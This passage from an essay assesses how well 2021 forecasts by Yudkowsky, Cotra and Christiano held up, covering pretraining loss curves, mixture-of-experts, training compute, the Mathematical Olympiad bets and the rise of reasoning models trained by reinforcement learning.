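Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive models from June 2024 to February 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can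 compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

OpenAI's flat stretch probably had more to do with the company's choices than with a limit on what networks can learn. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, reached 0.876, so extra size still helped when OpenAI tried it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. On this account, two years of research then produced gains all at once. Part of the flat stretch may also be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures aren't adjusted for a change in how its models split text into tokens. If each token covers more text, it is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse.

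Yudkowsky may even have been right about loss, in a way that hardly matters. Under the Chinchilla formula from 2022, no model can get below 1.69, and GPT-3's loss is 2.00. A GPT with Cotra's 300 trillion parameters, trained on 650 trillion tokens, would have a loss of

1.69 + 0.005 + 0.03 ≈ 1.72,

only 14% below GPT-3's. So the loss of any such model has to level off not far beyond GPT-3. But he also expected ability to level off, and small reductions in loss have come with large gains in ability.

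The word "exact" excludes nearly all the leading models since 2021 from his claim, because developers have changed the transformer's design and added new kinds of training. Perhaps the closest public test is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It kept GPT-3's basic design with modest changes and used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. It did about as well as GPT-4 on standard tests. Meta had used much smaller models to forecast its score on a set of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low, so there was no sign of levelling off. But the network in Cotra's calculation has 740 times as many parameters as Llama. No one has built a GPT that large, and no one is likely to because training it would be so expensive, so the claim as he worded it remains untested. Anyone who took it in 2021 as a reason to expect AI to stall soon after GPT-4 would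 have been badly wrong.

### Mixture-of-experts

"Exact" excludes changes such as mixture-of-experts, the technique Yudkowsky used as an example of how methods might change. He wrote that its success was "not my mainline prediction", but it is now standard. Most of the best models with downloadable weights use it, and Google said in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 did too. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their leading models.

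In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many small networks, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a score for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. In DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight of them, plus one that processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about

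6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

an eighteenth of what it would have taken if every token had used every parameter. The true saving is smaller, because an ordinary network with 671 billion parameters would also predict text better. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about twofold.

Yudkowsky imagined developers training "slices of brains" and joining them, but in practice developers train the experts and the router of a mixture-of-experts model together in one run. He had reason to take the technique more seriously, because Google researchers had described such a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. It learned several times faster than an ordinary network using the same compute per token.

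The mistake barely weakened his argument. He had said that even a small change like this would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut the compute needed by more than the halving she assumed every two or three years. A single twofold saving is about what she had allowed for, so mixture-of-experts alone wouldn't have upset it.

### A cheaper route than a brain-sized model

Yudkowsky was more confident that AGI's makers would not build it by training "entire brain-sized" models on trillions of examples. Developers have not come close to doing that so far. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable yet, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. Cotra's central estimate of the training compute needed with 2020 methods, under her medium-horizon anchor,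 was 300 million times 10^26 FLOP.

McCandlish's statement also makes the growth rates in the previous section harder to interpret. If training compute grew from GPT-3's level to 10^26 FLOP in six years, it grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, slightly less than Cotra and Davidson assumed. At Epoch AI's rate of 5, the largest run of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish's statement and Epoch AI's rate can both be correct if other companies have trained with far more compute than Anthropic. But if models that used under 10^26 FLOP are among the best in the world, better methods have contributed more than the compute trend suggests. The figure also covers only a single training run, and Kaplan adds that developers still need huge amounts of compute for experiments and generating training data.

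The prediction does little to distinguish the two sides, because Karnofsky had also expected developers to find a method that needed less computing power than Cotra had calculated. Yudkowsky put it more memorably, but he didn't say what the method would be.

Yudkowsky's median for AGI, "well before 2050", can't be scored until AGI arrives or fails to. It looks better than Cotra's 2050 because most estimates have since moved earlier. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander calls Yudkowsky's reasoning "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky had argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster before then. Alexander thinks AI is ahead of Cotra's schedule because deep learning itself is producing results early. Yudkowsky's forecast deserves some credit, but "well before 2050" could mean 2030 or 2042, and the difference matters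 to someone choosing a career or a research programme.

### Christiano on short tasks

Christiano expected scaling to produce human-level behaviour on short tasks within 10 to 20 years. He thought this would happen in models with 10^12 to 10^16 parameters, within a factor of 100 of his figure for the brain.

He correctly predicted what would happen but was too cautious about the timing. After only five years, the best public models can do some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, by METR's measure. They still do worse on some kinds of short task, including physical ones, but his date of 2031 seems more likely to be too late than too early.

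Christiano's prediction about model size is harder to judge, partly because the leading American companies don't publish their parameter counts. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters, which is the bottom of his range, and DeepSeek-V3 falls just below it. The mixture-of-experts design also makes the count ambiguous, because Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion parameters for each token, about a thirtieth of his minimum. His range spanned a factor of 10,000, so a result near its edge is only a modest success.

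Christiano also predicted that developers would train these models mostly to imitate what people do over short stretches, then adjust them using "much smaller amounts" of feedback on longer tasks. Pretraining on human text matches the first part well. The second part held until about 2024, but training on feedback has since taken up much more of the compute. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, it said it had run this training at the same scale as pretraining.

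### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano's clearest bet was on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians try to prove six difficult results over two days. Yudkowsky gave an AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold. Christiano first said under 4%, then read ten years of past problems and found that an AI could often win gold while skipping the hardest ones. He raised his figure to 8% and wrote that he deserved "to lose some points regardless".

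In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into the proof-checking language Lean, and the systems took days to solve some of them. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contestants' time limit.

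Yudkowsky narrowly won this comparison. Both thought the outcome unlikely, but he gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two. Against Christiano's first answer, the factor would be at least four. Yudkowsky had also guessed that progress required a new trick for searching through proofs, comparable to the one that made AlphaGo possible, but the 2025 winners were general-purpose language models that wrote out their reasoning.

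Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case problem 3 counted instead. That exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved, but not problem 3. In 2025 neither company's model solved problem 6. His prediction was therefore technically right, but only because of the exception.

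The Olympiad also tests Yudkowsky's claim that people get no more than about two years' warning. In the same exchange, he doubted that anyone could reliably say what AI would not do more than two years ahead. At the time, the median Metaculus forecast for Olympiad gold was 2039, on a version of the question that also required the developer to release the model. The gold came less than four years later, and the first really strong sign, DeepMind's near miss, came only one year before it. Christiano had replied that the amount of warning depends on how long and steady the trend is, and that theorem proving had attracted little money and had no good record to extend. This seems to me to explain why the milestone surprised people, and it allows for longer warnings where there is a good trend.

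### How reasoning models work

The models that won gold in 2025 were reasoning models, and how to classify them is the main disagreement in scoring the 2021 predictions. OpenAI introduced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. To build a reasoning model, developers take a model already trained to predict text and train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of imitation. They give it a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes several attempts, writing out its reasoning each time before answering.

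In a simple version of the method, the reward r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The parameters then change in proportion to

Σ (r − average r) × gradient of log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to that attempt, and the sum runs over all the attempts. If 4 attempts out of 16 are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The model becomes more likely to reason in the ways that worked. No one has to show it how to reason, and over many problems it picks up habits such as checking its work and starting again after a mistake.

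If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time, which is one reason it was not practical before good pretrained models existed.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they run. Each token takes about 2 FLOP for every parameter in use, so writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer takes at least a hundred times as much compute as writing 500. Developers can use even more compute by running many attempts and choosing among them. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

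### A new paradigm or more scaling?

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, so loss doesn't explain the difference between them. Kaplan made this point using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of ability. The figures below are from 机器之心's account of the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
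| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining but was not a reasoning model, gained 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with hardly any change in loss. Scores similarly rose from 130 to 140.5 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while the loss stayed the same. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

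Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is good evidence that reasoning was a new method. A forecaster who extended the pretraining curve from 2021 would have missed the change.

Yudkowsky's own definition also supports this view. He described past paradigms by how each used computing power: chess programs that searched through moves, then programs that learned from large amounts of data without a long training phase, then huge networks that learned first and ran afterwards. Reasoning models differ again because they use much more computing power after training. By this standard he was right that another shift was coming, and it came only three years later.

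Alexander disagrees in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where he calls the change a "kink" in the trend and doesn't think it is the kind of breakthrough he had understood Yudkowsky to be predicting. Reasoning models are still transformers trained by gradient descent. They improve fairly steadily with more compute, both in reinforcement learning and at run time, so forecasters can measure the new curve much as Kaplan's group measured the old one. They also combine search and learning, the two methods Sutton had recommended because they make good use of computation.

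Pachocki goes further, arguing that the later methods are mostly "harnessing the intelligence" that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. The jump to GPT-6.2 Astra fits this view, since it came with a large fall in loss. Ivanov's estimate from models with downloadable weights falls between the two positions. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ability has risen about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75% (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*). That would mean roughly half the recent progress came from better pretraining and half from everything else, though Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models.

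Progress sped up at different times at different companies, which is evidence against treating it as one smooth curve. In a late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, the date of each company's speedup depended on when it learned to use a particular method, which nobody could have predicted from trends in chip prices.

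People in the field had some warning of the method, though. In October 2021, weeks before Yudkowsky's essay, OpenAI researchers had a model write many solutions to each school mathematics problem in a set, and trained a second model to pick the best one. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that answered once. Readers of the paper therefore knew that extra compute at run time could substitute for a large increase in model size. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, writing that if AGI came as early as 2025, it might be by a route that "some modern researchers do know how to take".

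Reasoning is best counted as a new method within the old paradigm. Yudkowsky was right that developers would find a better use for their compute than Cotra's calculation assumed, and the compute forecasters were right that it would involve large networks, gradient descent and a lot of hardware. Neither side predicted in 2021 that the next big gain would come from having models produce longer chains of reasoning.

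### What the present approach can do

By 2026, reasoning models had gone far beyond school competitions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but told Mowshowitz's readers that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

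In September OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for a single agent running without a break. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. So people may have supplied some of the key ideas in both proofs, but AI turned them into finished mathematics.

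Neither result fits a technology that levelled off around GPT-4. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI links them to pretraining as well as reasoning, saying that a model with a loss of about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". Mathematics suits these models, though, because a computer can check a proof. Developers can therefore reward a model for finding one and discard any number of failed attempts. A computer can't check a business plan or a new theory of history in the same way.

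### What the two sides say now

In a comment on OpenAI's loss curve in November 2026, quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He had made the same complaint in 2021, that nobody knows what a given amount of compute will produce. The complaint applies to him too, since he had expected ability to level off at a loss not far below GPT-3's. As far as anyone has shown, he is right. Branwen's attempt in 2020 to predict from loss when human-level AI would arrive relied on a guess about people's prediction error, and the scaling laws did not specify which abilities would appear at which loss.

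Cotra, who now works at METR, welcomed OpenAI's figures and called loss "a natural metric to track". Unlike the FLOP in her 2020 forecast, loss already reflects the effect of better algorithms on pretraining, so no one has to estimate how fast those algorithms improve. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and Cotra and Denain had only OpenAI's curve to work with.

Kaplan, whose 2020 paper persuaded many people that compute could predict progress, has changed his emphasis the most. He now says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, and that a model's loss is a much better guide to what it can do than the total compute used to train it. According to 机器之心, he thinks a company might stay at the front of the field without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because researchers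 need it to find better algorithms.
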